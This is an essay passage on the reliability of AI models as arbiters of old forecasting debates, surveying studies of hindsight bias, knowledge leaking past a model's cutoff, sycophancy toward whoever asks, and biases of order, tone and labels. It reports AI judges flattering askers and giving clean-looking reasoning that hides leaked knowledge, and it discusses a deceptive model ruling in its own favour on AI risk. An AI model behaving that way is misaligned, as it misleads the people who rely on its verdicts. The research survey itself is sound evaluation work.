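*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the most careful test of outcome bias. It used 256 invented scenarios, each with two tools for the same job. One tool had worked in 80–93% of several hundred past runs and the other in only 50–70%. In the case most relevant here, an agent sensibly chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model read about this run and wrote a lesson for the future. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson and the full record of past runs, and chose a tool for the next run.

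The lesson should have made no difference, because the record still clearly favoured the better tool. But across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they received an irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake, while Qwen 3.8 Max made it 39% of the time. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 explained that a single failure was normal for a tool that failed about once in eight runs.

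Most of the effect came from scenarios with no information about whether failures were independent, where a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken. When models read in the record that failures were one-off events, the effect was about a quarter as large. Good luck had almost no effect, since models still almost always switched to the better tool after the worse one had succeeded by chance.

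The wording of the instructions may partly explain why results differed after good and bad luck. After a failure, the model was instructed to consider why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that someone made a mistake. Asking an arbiter for the "most wrong" comment has a similar implication. When Nakayashiki added a note asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate of mistakes fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that was the same after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Neither change worked for every model.

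The percentages don't apply to an arbiter, because these models were choosing tools rather than grading people. Other studies are closer to an arbiter's task, but this report has less detail about them. Nakayashiki reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgments shifted when the models could see a patient's complete timeline, including later events.

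Some newer models avoid the bias in simple cases. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely each outcome was, first without knowing what happened and then, in a separate session, after being told that the outcome had occurred and asked to set that aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overcorrected, rating the outcome a few percentage points less likely on average than before. Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were about 4 points higher.

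But Jhang's outcomes were single sentences in the prompt, and the models had no reason to have learned years of commentary about them. An arbiter judging a debate about the 2008 financial crisis has such commentary in its training data. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested models on events like this. It gave fifteen models American economic data for a particular month and had them write eight hypotheses about where markets would go. It then measured how much more often the hypotheses were pessimistic for 11 crisis months, six of them from 2008 and 2009, than for 36 calm ones.

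Adding the date to the data made this difference larger in all six of the 2026 models and in four of the five 2025 models. It had no clear effect in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When Jia labelled the data with dates that were five and a half years off, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 50 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by their false dates than by their true ones.

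If an arbiter reads letters from 2007 about house prices, the date alone may make the pessimist seem more sensible. Deleting the date would help only partly, because letters contain many other clues to when they were written. For one model, GPT-5.4-mini, such clues had a larger effect than the date did. It isn't clear whether newer training methods or just more recent training text made the 2026 models more sensitive to dates.

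### Telling the judge to ignore what happened

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to use only what people could have known at the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these questions, 201 had outcomes that came before every model's training cutoff, and the other 276 had outcomes that came after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets, because they would be forecasting in both cases.

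When the models weren't told to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, they had a Brier score of about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. People who forecast the earlier questions in the first two weeks after they opened scored 0.232, against 0.243 for the later questions, so the earlier ones weren't much easier. Adding the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' scores.

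A comparison of two models supports the view that leaked knowledge causes the rest. Questions about the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on them, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

The remaining gap was about 0.07 on average. On a question where 50% would have been a fair forecast, a gap of that size means giving about 58% to whatever happened. That bias is modest, but the instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions and only 33% on politics and world affairs, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage. The disputes that people most want an arbiter to settle are likely to be about politics and world affairs.

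Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably catch the leak. Sometimes the leak is obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the cutoff date it was supposed to observe. But Li and colleagues found that over 98% of the models' explanations contained no such violation, and the scores were still too good. In one of these explanations, a Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 2024. It started from a rough 10–20% and ended at 4%, with a sound argument that a careful human forecaster might have written.

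Models trained to reason at length had slightly cleaner explanations than the others but larger gaps (0.086 against 0.064). A well-argued account of what was foreseeable in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the arbiter has ignored the outcome. It would be better to test the arbiter beforehand on questions like these and check whether it does suspiciously well.

The wording of the instruction makes some difference. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models leak less later information when told to use only information from before a given date than when told to assume that today is that date. According to the paper, this suggests that the models respond to the phrasing and lack a stable grasp of what people knew at different times.

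Similar instructions also fail for other kinds of information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had two models make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. Telling the models to ignore that information reduced their average favouritism somewhat, but moved their individual answers further from the ones they gave when the information was missing. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.9 to 4.6 on the study's scale. Asking the model what it would have decided if it hadn't known raised the distance to 9.2.

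This suggests some caution about Jhang's result, which is also an average. A model that overcorrects in half the cases and undercorrects in the other half can look unbiased on average while misjudging every dispute.

Christian and Mazor solved this by removing the information from the case and sending the edited case to a fresh copy of the model. Removing it within the same conversation didn't work, because the model had already processed the full version. This supports having a separate session judge Ana's and Ben's letters without the later news. But for any event that was in the news, the fresh copy will have the outcome in its training data.

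### Models that stop at a certain date

A time-limited model avoids that problem because its training data contains only text written before a chosen date. For Ana and Ben, the ideal judge of what was reasonable in 2015 would be a capable model trained only on text from 2015 and earlier.

The main drawback of such a model is that it is less capable. Researchers have to train it from scratch, which is expensive, and the results are small by current standards. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) describes one larger attempt, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model tested in that paper, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion. A small model could probably judge whether driverless cars seemed likely in 2015, but it might lose track of who had conceded what over forty pages of letters. There is also less text to train on for earlier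 dates, and web pages often keep an old date after someone has edited them.

An open model downloaded today could help grade current debates in 2036, because it can't have learned what happens that year. It could estimate how plausible each side's claims had been, and a newer model could establish what happened. The saved model would be far more capable than the specially trained ones, and it costs little to store. This doesn't help with debates from 2015, because nobody had a capable model to save then.

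Anyone using an old model this way should check where its knowledge ends. Jia measured this by asking models about market outcomes month by month, and the results differed from the developers' stated dates by up to eight months. Five of the seven models with an official date stopped earlier than stated, which is the safe direction for an error. One matched its date, and the other's knowledge ran a month past it.

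Gao and colleagues use a similar test for single events. They give the model only a company name and a date and ask whether the company's shares rose or fell. In July 2020, Kodak's share price more than quadrupled at one point after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. When asked about that day without any mention of the loan, Llama 3.3 put the probability that the shares rose at about 99.99%. Across many companies, its recall of such price moves dropped to almost nothing for dates after its training cutoff.

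An arbiter's operators could ask the model the same sort of question about a dispute before giving it any of the letters. If its answer gives the outcome, they should look for another judge of what was foreseeable. This check may exclude some models unnecessarily, because recalling an outcome doesn't always affect a model's judgment. In Jia's tests, Llama 3.1 70B could recall many market outcomes, but adding the date didn't change its forecasts.

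### Rebuilding what people knew

Even a judge with no memory of the outcome needs someone to find documents from the time of the debate. Later knowledge can still get into the results of a search filtered by date, like Kota's.

The date on a page may be wrong, or the author may have updated the text later. Copies saved by an internet archive are safer, where they exist. The order of search results can also reveal something about the outcome, since a search engine may rank a 2015 page first because thousands of people linked to it after its warning came true.

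The search terms are harder to fix. One thread in Karpathy's project was about troubles at Theranos, the blood-testing company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal. A model that has learned about the fraud will search for and find early doubts about the blood tests, but it won't look for similar doubts about the many start-ups that turned out to be honest. The documents it collects would make the fraud look easy to spot in 2015, even if they were all genuine and correctly dated.

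The medical study *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) gives some idea of how large this effect might be. It had language models diagnose patients from a few pieces of evidence. The models got 33% of the diagnoses right when they had to decide what to look for one step at a time, and 73.5% when they could see the whole case, with the diagnosis still hidden, and pick out the same number of the most telling pieces. An arbiter that can see the whole story when it chooses its documents has a similar advantage over the people it is judging.

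Summaries written after the outcome is known can contain hindsight. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares hospital discharge summaries with notes from when the patient arrived. Models find the diagnosis much more easily from the summaries, whose writers already knew it and could leave out whatever had turned out not to matter. Some of the difference also comes from what the hospital had since learned about the patient. Histories and memoirs of a famous controversy probably have the same effect on an arbiter, so it should judge what was foreseeable from letters and other documents of the period.

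One protection is to choose the documents by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. The file could include everything that Ana and Ben cited, along with all articles about self-driving cars from a few newspapers in the months before they wrote. It would be long, and it might miss an obscure report that one of them should have read. But a model can easily read a long file, and neither side could complain that someone had picked the articles to suit the outcome.

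### Comparing forecasts with what others expected

Forecasts made at the time are useful because nobody can revise them later. If a prediction market or a survey of experts gave an event a 10% chance in 2015, that forecast is a better guide to how surprising the event was than anything an arbiter could reconstruct in 2025.

Such a baseline also solves most of the sunrise problem. The arbiter can credit forecasters for how much they improved on the general expectation, not for accuracy alone. Suppose the market put an event at 10% and it happened. The market's Brier score is 0.81, and someone who said 60% scores 0.16, an improvement of 0.65. If the market had instead put the event at 97%, someone who said 99% would have improved on it by less than 0.001. A commenter called yunwal made the same point about Karpathy's project, writing that boring but correct predictions are already "priced in".

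For each side of an old debate, the arbiter should take the baseline from the market price or survey closest to the day that side wrote. Li and colleagues used only the first two weeks of forecasts on each question, because later ones reflect news that arrived in the meantime. If Ben replied a year after Ana, and the market had moved from 40% to 20% in between, he deserves less credit for his doubts than if he had written first.

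Prediction markets cover only a small share of what people argue about, and as Muehlhauser found, old forecasts are often too vague to use. Nobody in 2015 was trading on whether driverless cars would be "common". A survey might have asked when half of all new cars would drive themselves, but the arbiter would have to guess what the answers implied about Ana's claim. The crowd can also be badly wrong for reasons a well-informed person could have seen. A baseline shows how far someone departed from the common view, but not whether they had a good reason.

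### Grading the reasoning separately

To find out whether a forecaster had a good reason, the arbiter can grade the argument ex ante, ignoring the result and using only what people could have known when the forecaster wrote.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, did something like this with forecasts by AI models. Their project Prophet Arena collects forecasts, each with a short explanation, on live prediction market questions. An AI judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five points: which sources the forecaster used, what evidence it took from them, how well it combined the evidence, whether the stated probability fitted the argument, and whether the forecaster recognised its own uncertainty.

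To check the judge, people scored 170 of the forecasts with the same instructions. On each of the five criteria, the average difference between human and AI scores was less than half a point. Half a point matters on this scale, because the average scores of the four best forecasters ranged only from 3.41 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 3.88 for GPT-5. The difference is harmless if people are a little stricter than the AI judge with everyone. But we can't tell from an average whether they are instead stricter with some arguments and more lenient with others, which could easily change which of two debaters wins.

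The explanations were also easier to grade than most old debates would be, because the forecasters had been told to explain themselves and had all received the same sources. People in an argument leave out whatever they think the other side already accepts. If Ben's letter says only that Ana is being naive about rare situations, the arbiter can't tell whether he had studied the subject or just read the phrase in a magazine. The arbiter should then say that the letters don't contain enough reasoning to grade.

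The grades will also suffer from outcome bias if the judge has learned the result. Operators can measure this by copying the design that Baron and Hershey used on students. They would take letters about an event too obscure for the model to have learned about, and write two endings, one in which the forecaster was right and one in which he was wrong. The judge would grade the reasoning with each ending and with no ending, in separate sessions. If the same letter averages 4.2 when the forecaster is right and 3.1 when he is wrong, the outcome is affecting the grade, and any verdict on reasoning that depends on a difference of about one point is unreliable.

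## Sycophancy and other biases in AI judges

Hindsight can distort an AI judge's verdict even when the person asking for it has no stake in the dispute. Often, though, one of the disputants will ask for the verdict, write the question, choose which letters to include and read the answer first. The judge can also react to features of the letters unrelated to who was right, such as their order, length or tone.

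*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such reactions from ordinary mistakes. A judge makes an error when it misses a false statement because it lacks the knowledge to spot it. It is biased when an irrelevant feature changes its verdict even though the quality of the answers stays the same. Bias is therefore easier to detect in an old debate. Even if nobody knows the right verdict on Ana and Ben, we can run a swap test, which means judging the case again with names, order or sides exchanged to see whether the verdict changes.

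### When both sides ask

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measure how far models favour the person asking (sycophancy). The tests use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were in, ask whether they behaved badly, and get a verdict from other users.

In the test closest to an arbiter's situation, a model judges each side's account of the same conflict in a separate session. The researchers took posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and paired each with a version told from the other person's point of view. The model could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. In an expanded version of the study, in 48% of cases, 11 models told both people that they were not at fault.

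In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A judge that clears both may be reacting to what each chose to mention rather than to who is asking. A judge that is lenient with everybody would also clear both, and the permitted answers do not include a verdict that neither was at fault. So the 48% probably overestimates pure sycophancy. It may be about right as an estimate of what happens when two people separately consult a chatbot about their quarrel, because real people also leave things out.

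Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs. They submitted each pair through each model's consumer website and through its API, the interface that software developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. Chance can't explain gaps this wide, since the websites gave the same result in all three attempts for 91% of the pairs.

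Companies add their own instructions to the consumer versions, which may explain the gaps, but the experiment couldn't isolate a cause. Knowing which model will serve as arbiter is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave. Two people who agree to consult DeepSeek's model may be treated quite differently depending on whether they use the website or pay a programmer to send the letters.

ELEPHANT also scores single replies, including on whether the model accepts the assumptions in the question. Cheng and colleagues found that models did so in 90% of their replies to people seeking personal advice, compared with 60% for human advisers. If Ana asks "Why did Ben fail to see how common driverless cars would become?", a model with this habit will explain why Ben failed, even though nobody has established that he did. *FIGS* (2026) points out that some of the other single-reply scores count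 ordinary warmth as sycophancy. Those scores are less useful here because an arbiter can be kind to Ana and still rule against her.

The person asking has trouble noticing sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. So if Ana tells Ben that the arbiter seemed very fair, that is weak evidence that it was.

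### Arguing with the verdict

Whoever loses a ruling will want to object if they can talk to the arbiter. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi tested how models respond to objections by showing them the same conflicting answers in two ways. In one, the model had already given the first answer, and a user replied with an argument for the second. In the other, the model saw both at once and chose between them. The models endorsed the second answer more often when it came as a user's reply.

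The content was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the conversation. If the arbiter rules for Ben and then switches to Ana after she objects, the switch is weak evidence that her objection was good. But some objections are good, and an arbiter that never changed its ruling would be worse. It would be safer to have a fresh session compare the original ruling and Ana's objection as two documents, without telling it that either comes from the person asking.

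### How training produces sycophancy

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages. They first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to imitate example answers to users' requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

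Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared sycophancy across training stages in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage. They used three tests: whether the model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and part of the ELEPHANT benchmark. Every model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

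On the opinion test, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree, Tülu 3 sided with the user 72% of the time after pre-training, 85% after instruction tuning and 92% after preference training. For OLMo 3, however, the largest increase on that test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards the model for answers a program can check. This is odd, because checking answers this way shouldn't reward agreement with the user.

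Preference training could still be indirectly responsible. Larger models that had been through it wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, so the small models may have learned sycophancy by imitation. All three small models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody outside the big companies can repeat the experiment on the models that people would use as arbiters. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that fixing one stage of training removes sycophancy.

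Chatbot training data marks each message with a role such as "user". In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the name "John" in place of "user" and found that it was about as sycophantic towards people with names that hadn't appeared in that training as towards John. So an arbiter can favour Ana without having learned anything about her, just because it treats her as the person it is answering. Hiding her name won't help much if the request still includes "I thought driverless cars would be common". If the request comes from someone who takes no side and refers to both parties in the third person, it contains no opinion of the asker's for the model to agree with.

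### Sycophancy or reasonable updating

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its estimate after hearing it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. If a traffic engineer says that driverless cars are common in her city, the arbiter should take that into account whether or not she is the one asking.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking each question in three ways. The first version includes no opinion, the second adds that a named person believes the outcome will happen, and the third adds that the user believes it. Any shift in the model's answer between the first and second versions shows how much weight it gives to anyone's opinion. Any further shift in the third shows how much extra weight it gives to the user's opinion, even though the user has offered no better reasons than the named person.

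The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were acceptable in a given culture. Atwell and colleagues measured shifts in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The table shows how their average shifts for three models would change a starting estimate of 50%.

| Model | After another person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
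| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened no matter who held the opinion, so a test without the middle version would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. Llama's shift was entirely due to the opinion being the user's. The both-sides test in ELEPHANT has no middle version.

In an old debate, even the part of the shift that looks reasonable can be wrong. Ana would believe she was right in 2015 whether or not she was, so her saying so has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely move the arbiter. Her statement that by "common" she meant "easy to hail" is better evidence, though weaker than something she wrote at the time.

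Small shifts can matter when a case is close. Ben was sure to win as long as q, the degree to which Ana's claim is true, stayed below 0.425. If a judge would put q at 0.4 without seeing anyone's opinion, the three models' total shifts would raise it to between 0.44 and 0.54 when Ana asks. Ben would no longer be sure to win, because the outcome would depend on what the probability words meant.

### Order, length and tone

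To measure other biases, researchers usually give a judge two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and then change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on two language models from 2024 and five from 2026. They also sent each original case twice, because a judge's verdict may change even when the input doesn't. If 10% of verdicts change when the answers are swapped and 4% change on a plain repeat, the bias is 6 percentage points.

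By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of one older judge's verdicts and 21% of the other's, but at most 6% for any newer judge. The standard remedy for the remaining bias is to run the comparison in both orders. This is harder with a real correspondence, because Ben's letter answers Ana's and makes little sense if it comes first. The arbiter's operators could instead extract each person's claims and present the two lists in both orders, but this might lose the record of who conceded what.

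AI judges used to favour longer answers. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a fixed piece of harmless padding swayed the smallest judge in 55% of cases, against about 13% for the strongest family of models tested. Lukassen and colleagues found that the newer judges had begun to penalise padding, and all five marked down the better answer too often when it was the padded one. If Ana wrote thirty pages and Ben wrote three, an older judge might have favoured Ana for the extra pages, while a newer one might penalise her for them.

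Emotional tone is a more persistent problem. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the 2026 judges reacted to them at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did. The effect was very large in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. A typical model of this kind fell from 99% accuracy to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear as well as more emotional, which would justify part of the drop. But people in long arguments do get angry, and a judge with this bias could rule against the angrier person when that person is right.

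Zhou and colleagues also list a bias towards assertive wording. Their example is an answer that begins "Undoubtedly" and then gets a simple comparison of two decimals wrong. This bias would be especially harmful in an arbiter. A forecaster who writes "probably, though I could be wrong about the timing" has told the arbiter how confident they are, while one who writes "undoubtedly" has claimed near certainty and should receive a much worse score if the prediction fails. An arbiter that favors confident prose would reward overconfidence when its job is to measure it.

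An AI judge can do well overall but badly on questions where two sides disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate exam questions before a third model that acted as judge. The judge's final answers were right 66–72% of the time, better than the debaters managed alone. But when one debater had started out right and the other wrong, the judge chose a wrong answer 37–46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the debaters. People only bring contested questions to an arbiter, so its accuracy on those questions is what matters to them. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference to its overall accuracy.

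Irrelevant features also change verdicts mainly in close cases. The typed decision models report a probability with each verdict, so Lukassen and colleagues could see how confident the models had been in the verdicts that changed. Across most of their tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and added citations, which could also overturn confident verdicts when they appeared in the better answer.

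### Labels of date and author

Old debates come with dates and names. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether these affect a verdict by adding false labels to pairs of texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of explanations written for lay readers and 100 pairs of short stories. The study labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text.

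| Judge and texts | First text "2025", second "1950" | First text "1950", second "2025" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

A date can be fair evidence about an explanation, since someone writing in 1950 could not have used later discoveries. It is much weaker evidence of which of two stories is better, yet GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points. Gemini's 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts, which could be chance.

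A bias toward newer text wouldn't favor either side in a debate between two people writing in the same month. It could do harm when one side's case is a book from 1968 and the other's is a critique from 1995. The later writer had 27 more years of evidence, so an arbiter comparing their foresight should give the earlier writer some credit for working with less, but a judge with this bias would favor the later one.

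Authorship labels also affected GPT-4o's choices. It chose the first explanation 62% of the time when that explanation was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Debates are often between a professor and an amateur, and the professor's title is some evidence of who understood the subject. But their letters are better evidence, and an arbiter that has them in full should need the title very little. Removing names and titles is easy in principle, though the arbiter may still recognise famous debaters from their arguments.

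The judges gave a short reason for each choice, citing clarity, fluency or completeness but never a label. A written justification therefore can't show that an arbiter ignored a name or a date, just as an explanation that didn't mention the outcome couldn't show that a model had ignored it.

Citations have a less predictable effect. Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to answers and found that this made typed decision models less likely to choose those answers. Accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. The 2026 language models also marked down better answers that had a citation. Distrusting an invented source may be good judgment, and the experiment did not test real citations. But in a debate judged twenty years later, an AI judge may mistake a genuine reference to a forgotten trade magazine for an invented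 one.

### Good outcomes, bad outcomes and "cannot tell"

Many disputes are about whether something will go well, so a judge that expects good outcomes would favour one side. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a tilt in 16 models. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their score is

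success − (100 − failure)

and they call a model optimistic if it is positive. Fourteen models had positive scores, up to 16.6 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 10. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores of 5.1 and 7.7. When a scenario stated the true rate, the models simply repeated it and the tilt disappeared.

However, the formula is the same as success + failure − 100, which treats the two outcomes alike. A model that overestimates the probability of whatever outcome it is asked about would get a positive score without being optimistic. An optimistic model that gave 80% for success and 20% for failure, when the right figures were 60% and 40%, would score zero. The results are better evidence that models are inconsistent than that they are optimistic.

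The inconsistency still matters for an arbiter because it gives an advantage to whoever words the question. A model with a tilt of 10 points might give a 55% probability that Ana's prediction came true, but also 55% if asked for the probability that it failed. Asking both ways and averaging removes the advantage: (55 + (100 − 55))/2 = 50. Warning the model is less effective. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its estimates fell by 3.6 points on average, about a third of its tilt.

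The models also differed in how often they declined to judge. Depending on the model, between 2% and 30% of answers were exactly 50%, and Cho and Koshiyama excluded these as refusals. Most other tests of AI judges force a choice between two answers, so they don't show whether a judge would call a case undecidable. The resolvers that Bosse and colleagues built hardly ever annulled a question, and an arbiter that did so as rarely would name a winner in debates that had none. Two arbiters might also disagree about Ana and Ben only because one answers "cannot tell" more readily.

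### When the judge has an interest

An AI arbiter may favour text that resembles its own. Earlier research that Marioriyad and colleagues cite found that language models prefer their own answers to those of people and other models, and linked this preference to the models' ability to recognise their own style. This bias could affect arguments from 2026, though not letters from 2015, because many people now have a chatbot draft or polish what they write. If Ben used an early Claude model and the arbiter is a later one, it might favour his letters because of their style. Having a third model paraphrase both sides' arguments would reduce the resemblance, though it could also change their meaning.

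There is little sign, however, that models favour AI, or a well-known AI company, when a label is all they have to go on. In the experiments of Marioriyad and colleagues, both judges preferred texts labelled as human to texts labelled as the work of a language model. The shift was 4 to 6 points for explanations and 16 to 22 points for stories. Lukassen and colleagues labelled the worse of two answers with the name of a strong model, such as GPT-5.6, and the better one with the name of a weak model. None of the five 2026 language models they tested, including one from OpenAI, showed a clear bias towards the strong model's name.

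But those judges were choosing the better explanation or story, and the result didn't affect AI companies. People in the field most want to settle debates about AI itself: how fast it would advance, whether its makers would keep their promises, and whether it would be dangerous. A developer that trains its model to speak carefully about the company's products, or about AI risk, may unintentionally bias such verdicts. Running Forethought's flip tests with the company names swapped can reveal favouritism towards one firm. A panel of models from competing firms would also help reveal it. Neither method would reveal a bias that all AI companies share, such as a tendency to describe AI as beneficial.

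Suppose a very capable model is asked to settle an old dispute about whether advanced AI would deceive people in pursuit of its own aims, and it rules that the worriers were wrong. A trustworthy model would give this ruling if it were true, but a deceptive model would give it too. The ruling therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave everyone's views roughly where they were. The opposite ruling would be more informative, because a deceptive model would have little reason to give it.

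Some disputes about AI don't have this problem. People can check for themselves whether capabilities jumped suddenly or rose steadily, because the evidence is in dated records. An arbiter could find and arrange those records without anyone having to trust its conclusion.

### Whether capability cures bias

Proposals to use a future AI as an arbiter rest partly on the hope that more capable models will judge more fairly. *When the Judge Changes* offers some support for this. It tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of pairs when the answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models did so in 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.957.

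This strong correlation rests on very few separate observations. The successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, so together they count as little more than one data point. The newest release, M2.7, had the highest rate of changed verdicts in the family, 14.7%, so later MiniMax releases were not always fairer judges.

Part of the correlation is also arithmetic. When a judge changes its verdict with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If it changes a share f of its verdicts, its accuracy a, averaged over both orders, can't exceed 1 − f/2, which means

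f ≤ 2(1 − a)

A judge that is right 95% of the time can therefore change at most 10% of its verdicts when the order is reversed. As a judge's accuracy on a test approaches 100%, its order bias on that test must approach zero. But the judge may still be biased in disputes where it is unsure, which are the ones where bias can affect the verdict.

Lukassen and colleagues' figures are better evidence that order bias is disappearing, since they come from recent models by several companies. But the same 2026 judges reacted to emotional tone and citations as strongly as the older ones did, and they penalized padding, which the older ones had rewarded. Order bias may have fallen because researchers have complained about it for years and it is easy to measure, which gave developers a motive and a way to reduce it. If so, we should expect less progress on biases that nobody has tested for.

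Sycophancy doesn't follow capability in any simple way either. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more sycophantic. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found less sycophancy on ELEPHANT's both-sides test in DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The 39-point gap that Klem and Peters found between DeepSeek's website and its API appeared even though both nominally used the same model.

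Developers' choices after pre-training seem to matter at least as much as model size. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of the same models before and after post-training. The score they call optimism fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 had a positive score, while its larger Opus and Sonnet models had negative ones.

A more capable arbiter will probably be better at finding old records and following a long argument. Someone will have to measure its fairness separately once the model exists, preferably on disputes where the right answer is unclear. Running each dispute with Ana as the asker, then Ben, then a stranger would take a few minutes. If the winner depends on who asked, the verdict isn't worth accepting, however capable the model is.

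## Judges that have already read the dispute

Changing who asks for the verdict won't reveal a preference for Ben that the model acquired in training. A model could acquire such a preference if the dispute was public. According to Anthropic, training data includes personal websites and blog posts, where people often argue about the future. A model built in 2036 will probably have trained on a public debate from 2026, the replies to it, and ten years of opinions about who won. Private letters like Ana's and Ben's are safer, but the model will still have trained on many public arguments in which other people took the same two sides.

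Contamination is a judge's prior exposure to the disputed texts, or to commentary on them, that can sway its verdict. Not all prior knowledge is contamination. The arbiter has to know or look up how many driverless rides there were in 2025, even though knowing the outcome can cause hindsight bias, but it doesn't need an essay saying that Ben won. Often the same page contains both facts and commentary. An article reviewing old predictions may give Waymo's ride figures in one paragraph and mock Ana in the next, and a model that trains on the page learns from both.

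### Remembered texts and later commentary

Training on the letters themselves probably does the least harm, since the arbiter has to read them anyway. But the arbiter may confuse the text the parties submitted with something from its training data, such as a misquotation that became better known than the original.

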